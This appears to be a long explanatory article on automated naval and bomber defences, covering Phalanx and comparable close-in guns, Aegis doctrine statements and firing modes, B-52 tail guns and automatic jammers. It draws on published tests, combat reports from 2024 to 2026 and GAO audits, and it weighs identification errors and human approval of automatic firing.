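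The claim is probably right about the mounting, but it matters less on a ship where other equipment can help. A combat system that combines radar tracks with IFF replies can pass targets to the gun or change its mode. Newer mountings also have infrared and video cameras, which The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes as a useful visual way to tell friend from foe. But someone has to look at the picture, so the cameras help most when there is time to look.

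When a gun works alone in automatic mode, even a valid encrypted reply would not affect whether it fires. The design doesn't exclude aircraft either, since the U.S. Navy's official fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists them among the threats that Phalanx engages.

The rules by themselves give little protection to an aircraft landing on a carrier. It is closing on the ship and could certainly hit it, so only the speed limits can make the computer ignore it. A fighter lands at roughly 70 m/s, while a propeller-driven attack drone may fly at 50 m/s. Any minimum speed high enough to exclude the fighter would therefore make the computer ignore the drone too. The crew can't solve this problem with a speed setting alone, and the obvious safeguard is to keep the gun out of automatic mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

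### How the other systems compare

Goalkeeper, the Dutch counterpart to Phalanx, can check IFF, so omitting IFF from a close-in gun is a design choice. Goalkeeper's search radar can handle up to 18 targets at once, and its seven-barrel gun fires 30 mm shells, which are heavier than those of Phalanx.

According to one published figure, Goalkeeper takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a missile at twice the speed of sound to destroying it, firing as the missile closes from 1,500 m to 300 m. At about 680 m/s, the missile covers those 1,200 m in 1.8 seconds, which leaves 3.7 seconds between detection and the first shot. The missile would then be about 4 km away at detection, so the figure applies to a target that the radar detects long after it could have come over the horizon. If the kill came at 300 m, large pieces could still reach the ship, so the shells would need to set off the warhead or smash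 the missile thoroughly.

The Russian AK-630 also fires 30 mm shells, but its radar and fire-control equipment are elsewhere on the ship, so it depends more on the rest of the ship than the self-contained Phalanx does. Kashtan, another Russian system, puts two 30 mm guns and short-range missiles on one mounting. The missiles engage first, and the guns fire at whatever gets past them.

SeaRAM keeps the radar and camera of Phalanx but replaces the gun with a launcher for Rolling Airframe Missiles, small interceptors that home on the target by themselves. Kunstmann notes that this gives it a longer reach than the gun. If the interceptor averages 600 m/s and launches when the attacker is 8 km away, it meets a 300 m/s missile about 5.3 km from the ship and a 1,000 m/s missile at 3 km, twice as far out as the gun's rounds could. At 3 km, most of the wreckage should fall into the sea well short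 of the ship.

| System | Weapon | What it automates | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 20 mm gun | Every step from search to assessment | Opens fire at 2 to 3.6 km; effective to about 1.5 km |
| Goalkeeper | 30 mm gun | Every step, including an IFF check and the choice of the next target | Effective to 1.5 to 2 km |
| AK-630 | 30 mm gun | Tracking, aiming and firing, with separate radar | Up to about 4 km |
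| Kashtan | Two 30 mm guns and missiles | Detection, identification, sharing targets among mountings, and engagement | Guns to about 4 km; missiles to about 8 km |
| SeaRAM | Homing missiles | Phalanx's search and tracking, followed by launch | About 9 km |

The ranges are only a rough guide because some are the maximum distance at which a weapon can engage a target, while others are the distance at which it is likely to destroy one. The AK-630 therefore doesn't necessarily have twice the effective range of Goalkeeper.

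Ships with longer-range missiles also still need guns, because missiles need a minimum distance to work. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* describes two drones that approached the destroyer *Thomas Hudner*, one close behind the other. One of the ship's missiles hit the first drone less than a mile away. By then the second was too close for missiles, and the 5-inch deck gun destroyed it on the third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

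### Test results and makers' figures

Most of the evidence that these weapons work comes from tests. In 1975 the US Navy put a prototype Phalanx on an old destroyer, *Alfred A. Cunningham*, and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. Two years later, in trials aboard *Bigelow*, a pre-production gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. It also exceeded the Navy's reliability requirements.

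After Exocet missiles struck several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the U.S. Navy wanted to know how well Phalanx would work against such missiles. From 1983 it tested the gun aboard another old destroyer, *Stoddard*, against targets that included missiles with live warheads. The tests continued until 1990 and led to a new version of Phalanx and then to a new computer.

Tests like these are better at showing whether a gun can hit a missile than whether it can recognise one. The testers choose the day, clear the area, make sure the gun is loaded and working, and know that the next object to appear is a target. A gun that fired at everything that approached would do well in such a trial, and only a test that included friendly aircraft and harmless objects would expose the fault.

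Service conditions are also harder on equipment. NavWeaps cites a Navy database in which Phalanx was available 72 to 81 per cent of the time in fiscal years 1997 to 1999. NavWeaps attributes those figures to a version that only began sea trials in 1999, so they probably describe an earlier one. If two guns on a ship failed independently, at least one would have been available 92 to 96 per cent of the time. The Navy has upgraded its guns since then.

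Makers' totals of attacks defeated need similar care. By 2008 a spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, had credited the land version with defeating 105 attacks, mostly on bases in Iraq. That figure is hard to judge without the number of attacks that got through. It is also weak evidence of how well Phalanx would stop sea-skimming missiles, because the land version fires at rockets and mortar shells, which follow predictable arcs, and gets help from separate ground radars. Goalkeeper has shot down Exocets, Harpoons and drones in sea trials, but its best-known operational use was sinking empty pirate boats off Somalia.

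### Gravely and the 2026 war

The clearest combat case is from January 30, 2024, when the destroyer *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile with its Phalanx gun. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reported that this was the gun's first use in the Red Sea conflict. Officials told CNN that American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

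Phalanx is effective only inside about 1,500 m, so the fact that the missile came within a nautical mile (1,852 m) doesn't by itself suggest that the gun responded late. It is unclear why the missile got so close. A senior defence official would not tell Ziezulewicz why the ship had used the gun when it carried weapons with much longer range, but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. Another official declined to discuss with The War Zone how the ship had shot the missile down.

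The gun's mode has not been disclosed. If the missile was subsonic, as most cruise missiles are, about 20 seconds would have passed between handover and opening fire, enough for an operator to approve the shot. The *Gravely* engagement is therefore good evidence that Phalanx can destroy a cruise missile in combat, but not that it did so without a human command. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a gun that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. The War Zone judged that the ship had probably used decoys or jamming as well, which would make it harder to tell how much the gun contributed.

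The 2026 war with Iran added one reported close-in engagement. On May 7, during a ceasefire, Iranian forces attacked the destroyers *Truxtun*, *Mason* and *Rafael Peralta* in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the region, confirmed that the attackers used missiles, drones and small boats and that no US assets were hit. Unnamed officials quoted in CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* said the ships fired their close-in weapons. They also said the ships used 5-inch guns, machine guns and helicopters in a fight that lasted several hours.

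Those officials did not specify what the close-in weapons fired at or whether they hit it. The boats had come near enough for sailors on deck to shoot at them with small-calibre guns. Current Phalanx mountings have cameras that let an operator aim at boats by hand, so some or all of the firing may have been under manual control.

Totals for a whole deployment don't show how well close-in guns worked either. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer *Spruance* destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles there in 2026. A destroyer also has longer-range missiles and a 5-inch gun for such targets, so the total doesn't show how many its Phalanx destroyed, if any. Confirming that a close-in gun destroyed a missile in that war would require a record of which weapon fired at which target, and in which mode.

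## Combat systems that run a whole ship's defence

A Phalanx gun can only shoot at one target at a time. The destroyer that carries it also has missiles of several ranges, a deck gun, jammers and decoys, and the crew must match these to the incoming targets. On American cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis combat system does much of this matching. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the system's main radar can search for targets, track them and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets.

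The Navy began the Aegis programme because it expected Soviet ships and bombers to launch large numbers of anti-ship missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran Aegis missile defence, gave this account in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021. He also described five design requirements from a 1973 briefing by Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the early work: performance in bad conditions, short reaction time, firepower, availability and wide-area coverage. Druggan wanted 99.99 per cent availability, which would leave a ship without its combat system for about 26 minutes in a six-month deployment, compared with 18 days at 90 per cent.

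### From radar echo to launch

Suppose a missile flying 5 m above the sea at 300 m/s comes over the horizon 27.6 km away. Unlike the Phalanx search radar, the main Aegis radar doesn't have to wait for an antenna to turn back towards the missile, because its faces are fixed and it steers its beams electronically.

A computer called Command and Decision then merges the reports of several sensors into one track file, according to *The shield of the fleet*, an official Navy account (Watermolen, 2025). Each sensor has its own error and delay. Druggan pointed out that a target is never where the screen shows it, because it has moved since the radar pulse reached it. In a tenth of a second this missile moves 30 m, and one at 1,000 m/s moves 100 m.

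A textbook formula shows what merging can gain. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average of their readings has an error of

σ = σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two sensors have errors of 100 m and 50 m, the combined error is about 45 m, slightly smaller than the better sensor's error alone. But the formula only works if both sensors detected the same object. If the computer merges reports of two different aircraft, the track may describe a point where there is no aircraft. If it fails to merge two reports of one aircraft, the crew sees two aircraft instead of one.

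Aegis next identifies tracks, sorting them by position, height, speed, course, closest approach, IFF reply and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water (Montgomery, 2019, *Trust in the Machine*). Montgomery, a US Navy commander, gives the example of a track whose speed and height fit an aircraft and which answers in a military IFF mode. The system should label it a US military aircraft. The incoming missile doesn't answer, and it is far too low and fast for most aircraft.

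The computer must also rank the threats, and the closest isn't always the most urgent. A drone 15 km away flying at 50 m/s takes five minutes to arrive, while the missile 27.6 km away takes 92 seconds.

Choosing a weapon involves more trade-offs. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, listed some of them in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. The ship can fire a long-range missile early, wait and use another weapon, or attack the enemy aircraft before it launches its missile. Some interceptors need one of the ship's illuminators, radars that light up the target at the end of the interceptor's flight, and a destroyer has only three. Newer interceptors carry their own radar, which eases that limit.

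Finally, the weapon control computer works out where to send the interceptor. If the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and launches when the missile is 20 km away and heading straight for the ship, the two close at 1.3 km/s and meet after 20 ÷ 1.3 = 15.4 seconds, 15.4 km from the ship. If the crew picks the deck gun instead, Aegis passes the track to separate gun software, which corrects for the ship's motion, the weather and the type of shell, according to the U.S. Navy.

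Some Aegis ships can launch interceptors before their own radar detects the target. Druggan described cruisers and destroyers firing at missiles beyond the horizon with data from another ship or aircraft. The horizon then no longer limits when they can launch, provided that the outside data is accurate enough to aim with. Relying on outside data also adds new errors, because each platform measures its own position imperfectly and the data takes time to arrive.

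### Rules the captain approves in advance

How much of this the crew does by hand depends largely on doctrine statements, the if-then rules that it loads into the system. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, they define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. Here is an invented one, with invented numbers:

IF a track meets all of these conditions:

- it is in the air, closing, and within 30 km
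- its closest approach to the ship will be under 1 km
- its speed is between 150 and 1,500 m/s
- its height is below 150 m
- it has given no valid friendly IFF reply

THEN fire a missile at it without waiting for approval.

| Track, closing on the ship | Speed | Height | Friendly reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 5 m | No | Fires |
| Airliner | 220 m/s | 9,000 m | No | Holds: too high |
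| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 100 m | No | Holds: too slow |
| Friendly fighter | 250 m/s | 100 m | Yes | Holds: friendly reply |
| Friendly fighter with a broken transponder | 250 m/s | 100 m | No | Fires |

The rule handles the airliner correctly but treats the fighter with the broken transponder as a missile. An officer who remembered that the pilot had just reported a fault over the radio might avoid that mistake, but the rule doesn't take radio reports into account.

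Suppose the captain approves this statement in March and activates it at 2:00 one morning in June, and a missile appears at 2:40. The computer then only compares the missile's measurements with those in the statement. The captain had already decided in March that the ship should shoot anything that matched, and at 2:00 that the danger justified letting it do so.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the most detailed public description of how crews write these rules. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting statements for the missions and weapons it expects the ship to face. Only the captain can activate them, but may delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer. Crews usually prepare one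 set for when there is time to examine each track and another for when attackers threaten to overwhelm them. Galluch would group the second set so that one button activated all of it.

Statements can overlap. A second statement might make the system hold fire on anything in the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to their carrier. The fighter with the broken transponder would match both statements, and its safety would depend on which one took precedence. Ten statements that the crew can switch on or off separately give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A crew can't rehearse them all, so it makes sense to build a few packages and test those, as Galluch described.

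On arriving in a new region, the crew switches off the launchers and runs its statements against real traffic to see whether anything harmless triggers them. This test finds frequent false alarms but can easily miss rare ones. If false alarms arrive at random and none occurs in ten days, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a day, since a ten-day test at that rate would produce none about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At the same rate, a statement active for one hour would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, and a statement active for a month would almost certainly produce at least one.

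This supports Galluch's habit of sailing for months in the Gulf with the statements tested and ready but inactive. Activating them takes seconds. Peacetime tests may still understate the risk, because a battle puts more friendly aircraft near the ship, many of them flying fast and low.

### From Manual to Auto-Special

Scharre lists four Aegis settings for firing weapons. The crew can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

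| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and helps with aiming | Choose the target, work through the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the engagement | Make the final decision and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the weapon fires |
| Auto-Special | Selects targets that meet the doctrine statement and fires | Nothing, but can stop it |

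Despite its name, Auto SM is a semi-automatic mode, because nothing happens until a person acts. Only Auto-Special is fully automatic.

Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings in a simulator. In Manual, they went from target to launch in well under a minute. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took what Scharre called "a handful of heartbeats". The 300 m/s missile leaves 76 seconds for everything before the first launch, so Manual would be fast enough if it took 40 seconds. The 1,000 m/s missile leaves only 11.6 seconds, and even a 20-second Semi-Auto launch would come too late. The sailors knew that a single target was about to appear, so they were probably faster than a tired crew would be.

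Even in Auto-Special, people kept some control over firing. Aegis ships have a Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that physically cuts power to the launchers unless someone turns it to green. The tactical action officer kept it at red until Galluch gave the order, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In another run, the crew destroyed their simulated interceptor in flight, which is impossible with rounds fired from a Phalanx.

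Turning that key has the same effect as approving the shot when there is one track on the screen, but with ten tracks it approves firing at every one that meets the doctrine statement, including any the officer has not looked at. The officer therefore has much looser control in a mass attack, which is the Auto-Special mode's intended use. Work also describes the automatic modes as a way to cope with raids too large for human operators, and stresses that the crew can quickly take back control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

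Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately puts a human step before firing, through both the doctrine statements and the key. The operators she interviewed said this was because a decision to kill belonged to the commanding officer and because they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone. They were unsure how their doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones. The radar's error rate is secret, so outsiders can't check whether this distrust is justified.

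Montgomery thinks the practice is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the destroyer *Nitze* less than five seconds after the alarm to man battle stations. A missile at that speed would take about 27 seconds to arrive from the horizon if it flew 5 m above the sea, so most of that time had passed before the alarm. Automatic firing would save the time the crew spent on approval, but not any time lost because the radar detected the missile late.

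Calabrese goes further and says that against the fastest threats there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expects crews to supervise the automation, which Lockheed Martin sells, and to veto what they don't like, with the system showing its reasons or probabilities. Galluch, who had commanded an Aegis destroyer, considered manual control good enough for one or two missiles. A watch of ten or twelve people runs into trouble when it must also control fighters, fight small boats and launch a helicopter. The two views are compatible if a ship changes its settings with the threat, as Aegis allows.

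### Ships without Aegis

Aircraft carriers and amphibious ships mostly use the Ship Self-Defense System instead. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a chapter from an older Navy training manual, describes it as a network of software and commercial computers that links the ship's existing equipment. The system combines radar detections, intercepted radio emissions and IFF replies into composite tracks, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them, but it does not improve any single radar or gun.

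The crew can use the system in two ways. As an aid, it displays "recommend engage" and leaves the rest to the operator. In automatic mode, it can fire the weapons, jam, launch chaff or another decoy, or combine these responses. According to the manual, the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it is less than a minute.

The system's main advantage, according to the manual, is that it can coordinate weapons with jammers and decoys. Calabrese said that Lockheed Martin was building automated coordination into Aegis too. Coordination should save ammunition, since a ship need not fire a second interceptor at a missile that has already turned towards a decoy. But it also puts decoys and missiles under one automatic mode, although launching a decoy by mistake is very different from firing a missile by mistake. A cautious captain would want decoys to launch automatically and missiles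 to wait for approval, but the manual does not mention such an option.

### What crews did in the Red Sea and against Iran

From October 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, some of them aimed at merchant ships or at Israel. They used long-range missiles, deck guns and, on *Gravely*, Phalanx. The captains of *Mason* and *Carney* described occasions when they, not an automatic system, decided whether to shoot at ballistic missiles.

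Their accounts do not show which mode the system was in. A captain who says "shoot" could be approving a launch in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, or ordering someone to turn the key in Auto-Special. The mode is not public for any of the 2023 to 2026 engagements described here.

A crew can tell little about intent from a track. In December 2023, the crew of *Mason* shot down an attack drone heading towards the ship, but officials were not sure that the ship was its target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this month*). Shooting was still reasonable, since a drone that hits a ship by accident does the same damage. The decision would have been much harder if the track could have been a friendly aircraft. A year later, the crew of *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired on a friendly fighter, so a human decision can still be based on a false alarm.

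Reports from the 2026 war with Iran gave larger totals but less detail. According to *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026), the May 7 attack was apparently the first time the US military had formally confirmed that Iran directly targeted its destroyers during a transit. President Trump said that the missiles "were easily knocked down". The military was more restrained, saying that its forces had intercepted the attacks and struck Iranian launch and command sites in return.

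Trump also said that Iran fired 101 missiles at one carrier and that the defences shot down every one. Osborn (2026), in *U.S. Navy Ship Defenses*, quotes the remark along with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that Iran had consistently targeted carriers without hitting any. Even if the count is exact, the defences could have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, because at that rate they would still stop 101 missiles in a row about one time in twenty. The count also doesn't show how many missiles arrived together, or how fighters, escorts and the carrier itself divided the work.

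Iran's Revolutionary Guard, by contrast, claimed in September to have hit two American destroyers with ballistic missiles, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). The claim alone is weak evidence, since US Central Command had repeatedly denied similar Iranian claims in the spring. Both governments also have reasons to describe the fighting in their own favour. The public record is good evidence that Aegis ships can stop many missiles and drones, but it does not give a reliable success rate and cannot show whether automatic firing did better than firing with human approval.

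### Changing the software during a campaign

After *Carney*'s first engagement in October 2023, the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the region. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) describes how crews sent in a "storyboard" of each engagement along with recordings from their radars and combat systems. Specialists sent back advice, while engineers looked for technical fixes to Aegis. *Carney*'s captain praised this network of technicians at a media roundtable, according to Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations in Red Sea*.

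By March 2024 some ships in the Middle East had new software to help them counter drones. Sailors of the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier group tested the changes during training before the Navy sent the software to those ships. The centre's commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, said the changes had greatly increased capability but would not describe them, so it is unclear whether they improved detection, identification or something else.

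Fixes can now spread quickly because many ships share code. Druggan said that the Navy had cut about 13 versions of Aegis to three, and that the newest version in service received two significant upgrades a year. A mistake in shared code could also spread widely, so testing ashore matters more. The Navy's Aegis programme director at Dahlgren, quoted by Watermolen, said that engineers tell the fleet about known defects so that operators can work around them. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, warns that frequent software changes can force a navy to retrain its people regularly, and that scripted exercises may hide a decline in their technical skill.

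Lockheed Martin now uses AI to speed up part of this work. Mission data from ships goes to the company's AI centre, where analysts use it to update "weights" files, which contain adjustable numbers used by some Aegis software. The company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* gives the example of updates that help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks, and reports that the work takes hours instead of weeks.

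An update of this kind can change what a doctrine statement does even though its wording stays the same. If the software starts to treat a faint echo as a real object, that echo may trigger a rule that never fired in testing. A captain who tested the ship's statements before an update would have good reason to test them again afterwards with the launchers switched off.

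## Tail guns and jammers on bombers

The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955 with radar-aimed guns in its tail, 25 years before Phalanx went to sea. The equipment tracked an attacking fighter and aimed the guns, but a gunner decided whether to shoot and pulled the trigger. Bombers later relied on jammers, which can identify an enemy radar and respond to it automatically.

### Automatic aiming with a human trigger

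A tail gun has to point at where the fighter will be when the bullets arrive. Suppose a fighter 1,000 m behind the bomber is moving sideways at 50 m/s relative to it, and the bullets average 700 m/s. The bullets take 1.4 seconds to arrive, and by then the fighter has moved about 70 m, so the gun must point about 4 degrees ahead of it. Most gunners in the Second World War judged this angle for themselves. On the jet bombers that followed, a radar measured the fighter's position and a computer calculated the angle.

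The B-47's radar sat above a tail turret with two machine guns, later two 20 mm cannon, according to Travis AFB Aviation Museum's *Ancillary Aircraft Equipment*. The copilot operated the guns by remote control. The B-58's fire-control system also used the bomber's Mach number and the air density, which affects how quickly bullets slow down. *History of the B-58* describes two control panels at the defensive systems operator's station, one for aiming by radar and one for aiming by hand. The operator fired the gun with a button.

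The B-52's search radar could detect aircraft up to 12 miles (19 km) behind. The gunner watched the scope, chose an echo and locked the tracking radar on to it. In the *Arlie E. Judd Interview, 27 February 2001*, Judd, a former B-52 gunner, recalls that the radar then followed the target automatically. He had also heard that if the target launched a missile, the radar would follow the missile instead, but he had never seen it happen. Another gunner, Daniel Danish, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-52 Gunners* (2012) that after lock-on the system "did everything but pull the trigger for you".

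Leaving the trigger to a person made sense because the radar could also lock on to friendly bombers. B-52s often flew in groups called cells, and the gunner used the same radar to help the bombers behind keep their positions.

The gunner also had time to decide, so he needed help with aiming much more than with deciding. A fighter attacking from behind has to catch up with the bomber, and if it gains at 150 m/s, it needs about 74 seconds to close from 8 miles to 2,000 yards (1.8 km). A crew facing the fast sea-skimming missile described earlier has 6.6 seconds to classify it and decide.

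### Two confirmed MiGs over North Vietnam

B-52 gunners saw their heaviest combat in Linebacker II, the American bombing of North Vietnam from December 18 to 29, 1972. On the first night, Staff Sergeant Samuel Turner detected a fighter climbing from below and behind while a second one waited farther off. Turner fired about 700 rounds in six seconds and saw a huge explosion behind the bomber. The second fighter turned away about 15 seconds later.

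On December 24, Airman Albert Moore picked up an echo about eight miles away. It closed quickly and then held at 4,000 yards. Moore asked the pilot to manoeuvre and the electronic warfare officer, who ran the jammers, to release chaff and flares. Moore opened fire at 2,000 yards. The echo became three times as bright and vanished at about 1,200 yards.

The gunners claimed five MiG fighters during the campaign, but the Air Force confirmed only Turner's and Moore's. When an echo vanished from a gunner's radar, the fighter could have been destroyed or the radar could have just lost track of it, so investigators needed other evidence. A crewman on another B-52 had seen Moore's target explode in a fireball. Air University lists files on the Turner and Moore claims, which contain witness statements and the minutes of a claims board.

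Surface-to-air missiles were a greater danger to the bombers than fighters were, and the guns were no defence against missiles. Missiles brought down all 15 of the bombers shot down during Linebacker II, about one for every 49 sorties. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52 Tail Gunners 2*, enemy aircraft did not shoot down any B-52s during the war. That is weak evidence that the guns worked, since American fighters were also protecting the bombers.

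### An American missile and a B-52's tail

A radar that helps a gunner find fighters also gives away the bomber's position. In January 1991, early in the Gulf War, an American HARM missile, which homes on radar transmissions, reportedly damaged the tail of a B-52G over Iraq. An F-4G Wild Weasel, an aircraft that protects bombers by attacking enemy radars, had fired the missile.

The War Zone published the fullest account of the incident. In this version, the F-4G crew detected what was probably a real Iraqi anti-aircraft gun radar and fired without identifying its exact type. Many gun radars have similar signals, so the signal library, a stored list of known radars, grouped them under one general label, which apparently also covered the B-52's tail radars. The missile locked on to one of the tail radars and exploded just behind the bomber, tearing off nearly everything behind the fin. The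 B-52 dropped to within feet of the ground before the crew regained control, and they landed at Jeddah in Saudi Arabia.

Other accounts differ on why the missile went for the bomber:

- In Bent Corner's *The night an F-4G Wild Weasel fired a missile at a B-52G* (2007), a blog post, the F-4G crew mistook the tail-gun radar itself for an Iraqi gun site.
- According to We Are The Mighty's *Why the B-52 bomber no longer activates its tail guns*, the B-52's gunner reported an Iraqi fighter that was really the F-4G, and the gun radar locked on to it as the F-4G fired.
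- The War Zone also mentions a claim that the missile homed on the bomber's missile warning system, which used a radar of its own.

The accounts also disagree about the damage. *Aviation Ancestry* (In Flight USA, 2011) reports that the missile struck without exploding, and that the bomber received only enough repairs for a last flight to storage. The War Zone reports that it returned to service after repairs in Guam, with the nickname "In HARM's Way" on its nose.

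More formal records don't settle the matter. Van Geffen (2021), in *Joint Task Force Proven Force and the Gulf War (Part 1)*, mentions one B-52G that suffered "minor damage" while leaving its target on the first night. If this was the bomber that lost about two metres of its fuselage, "minor" is an odd description. *Coalition Fixed-Wing Combat Aircraft Attrition in Desert Storm*, a table based partly on the Air Force's survey of the war, lists a B-52G as damaged on January 17 and gives the cause as "SA-3/6?", meaning possibly one of two Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles.

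Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) reported that at least four of the more than 1,000 HARMs fired in the war had switched to friendly radars. Two hit American ground sites, killing one Marine and wounding three, and two exploded near American warships. The B-52 is not among those four cases, but they make its story plausible. It would not be surprising if the radars for a tail gun and an anti-aircraft gun looked alike, since the guns do much the same job.

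The Air Force stopped flying B-52s with gunners on October 1, 1991. We Are The Mighty links the change to the HARM incident, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says the reasons were to save money and cut 525 positions. It adds that longer-range air-to-air missiles had already put the gunner's job in question. The MiG that Moore fired on had first stayed 4,000 yards away, twice the range at which he opened fire, and a fighter with a missile that could hit from there would not have needed to come closer.

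### How automatic jamming works

An automatic jammer also depends on a signal library, but it responds by interfering with the radar instead of firing at it. The bomber can usually detect the radar before the radar detects it, because the radar's signal only has to reach the bomber, while the echo also has to travel back. When the distance doubles, the signal reaching the bomber falls to a quarter of its strength, and the echo reaching the radar falls to a sixteenth.

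The receiver measures features such as the signal's frequency, how many pulses arrive each second, and whether the beam sweeps past or stays on the aircraft. A high pulse rate suggests a radar that directs weapons at fairly short range, because a simple radar waits for the echo of one pulse before sending the next. At 2,000 pulses a second its range is limited to about 75 km, compared with 500 km at 300 pulses a second.

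The computer then looks for a match in the library. Here is an invented example, for a signal at 9.3 GHz with 2,000 pulses a second and a steady beam:

| Library entry | Frequency | Pulses per second | Beam | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy search radar | 2.9–3.1 GHz | 250–350 | Sweeps past | No |
| Enemy gun radar | 9.0–9.5 GHz | 1,500–2,500 | Steady | Yes |
| Friendly tail-gun radar | 9.2–9.6 GHz | 1,800–2,200 | Steady | Yes |

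The signal matches two entries, one hostile and one friendly. If nine enemy gun radars and one friendly tail-gun radar were equally likely to have sent it, the chance that it was friendly would be 10 per cent. Jamming a friendly radar by mistake, like releasing decoys by mistake, has minor consequences, so those odds could justify jamming but hardly firing a HARM.

Next, the computer ranks the signals by urgency, placing a radar that is guiding a missile towards the bomber above one that is only searching. It then assigns a response to each, such as noise that hides the bomber's echo or false echoes that make it appear to be somewhere else. An extra microsecond of delay makes an object appear 150 m farther away, so false echoes need much finer timing than a person could manage.

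The B-1B bomber's ALQ-161A does all this automatically. According to Military Periscope, it can start jamming a new signal while still jamming others on the same frequencies. The system has more than 108 replaceable units, weighs over 5,000 lb (2.3 tonnes) and uses about 120 kW, roughly as much as 100 American homes use on average. The manufacturer's page, L3Harris' *ALQ-161A B-1B Countermeasure System*, advertises automatic reactions with "man-in-the-loop" intervention. Under the official American definitions for weapons, that would be "on the loop".

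### What the auditors found

The auditor of the US Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the ALQ-161A several times. In 1987 GAO testified that the system's poor performance had limited the B-1B's effectiveness. The Air Force had been building the bomber while still developing and testing it. By the time tests between March and June 1988 exposed a fault in the basic design, the Air Force had accepted all 100 aircraft.

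The fault was in the receiver and processor, which identify threatening signals and start the response, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989). A powerful transmitter is little use if the system doesn't recognise the radar it should jam. New software could bring only limited improvement. The Air Force estimated that correcting the deficiencies as far as the design allowed would cost about $1 billion, half of it for an additional radar warning receiver. That came to roughly $10 million for each of the 97 bombers left after three crashes.

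The Defense Department replied that the most effective jamming technique had worked in flight tests. GAO answered that only 5 per cent of those tests were complete and that the technique had several limitations. The details are classified, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the working parts provided.

The B-1B's ALQ-161A jammer could also interfere with the bomber's own radar or altimeter, because it might transmit on the frequencies they used. The Air Force wanted the bomber to follow the ground automatically at 200 feet, at night and in any weather. At that height and 270 m/s, an unnoticed descent of 3 degrees would reach the ground in about 4 seconds. A separate system was supposed to prevent the jammer from interfering. The Defense Department said that an informal test had gone well, but GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (May 1991) reported that interference with some equipment still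 occurred in later tests under certain conditions. The Air Force did not consider this interference significant.

By then the Air Force had also dealt with the shortfall partly by renegotiating the contract's requirements, according to FAS's *AN/ALQ-161A Defensive Avionics System*. Laboratory results were promising, but in March 1991 GAO's testimony *Strategic Bombers* (1991) stated that the system had still not been shown to meet even the reduced specifications. A jammer that met those specifications would not necessarily have done what the Air Force first ordered.

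The Air Force cancelled production of the main modifications that same month because it had run out of money for them. Thirteen bombers were left without defensive electronics because the test programme had used their equipment. A year later, GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1992) advised against fitting the modifications until the design could meet future needs, because they offered only limited improvements in survivability.

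### Old jammers in 2026

The B-52's ALQ-172, another jammer, counters radar-guided missiles and the ground radars that direct weapons. Its development began in 1979 as an overhaul of an earlier system, according to Shephard Media's *L3Harris to repair Stratofortress and Hercules electronic countermeasures*.

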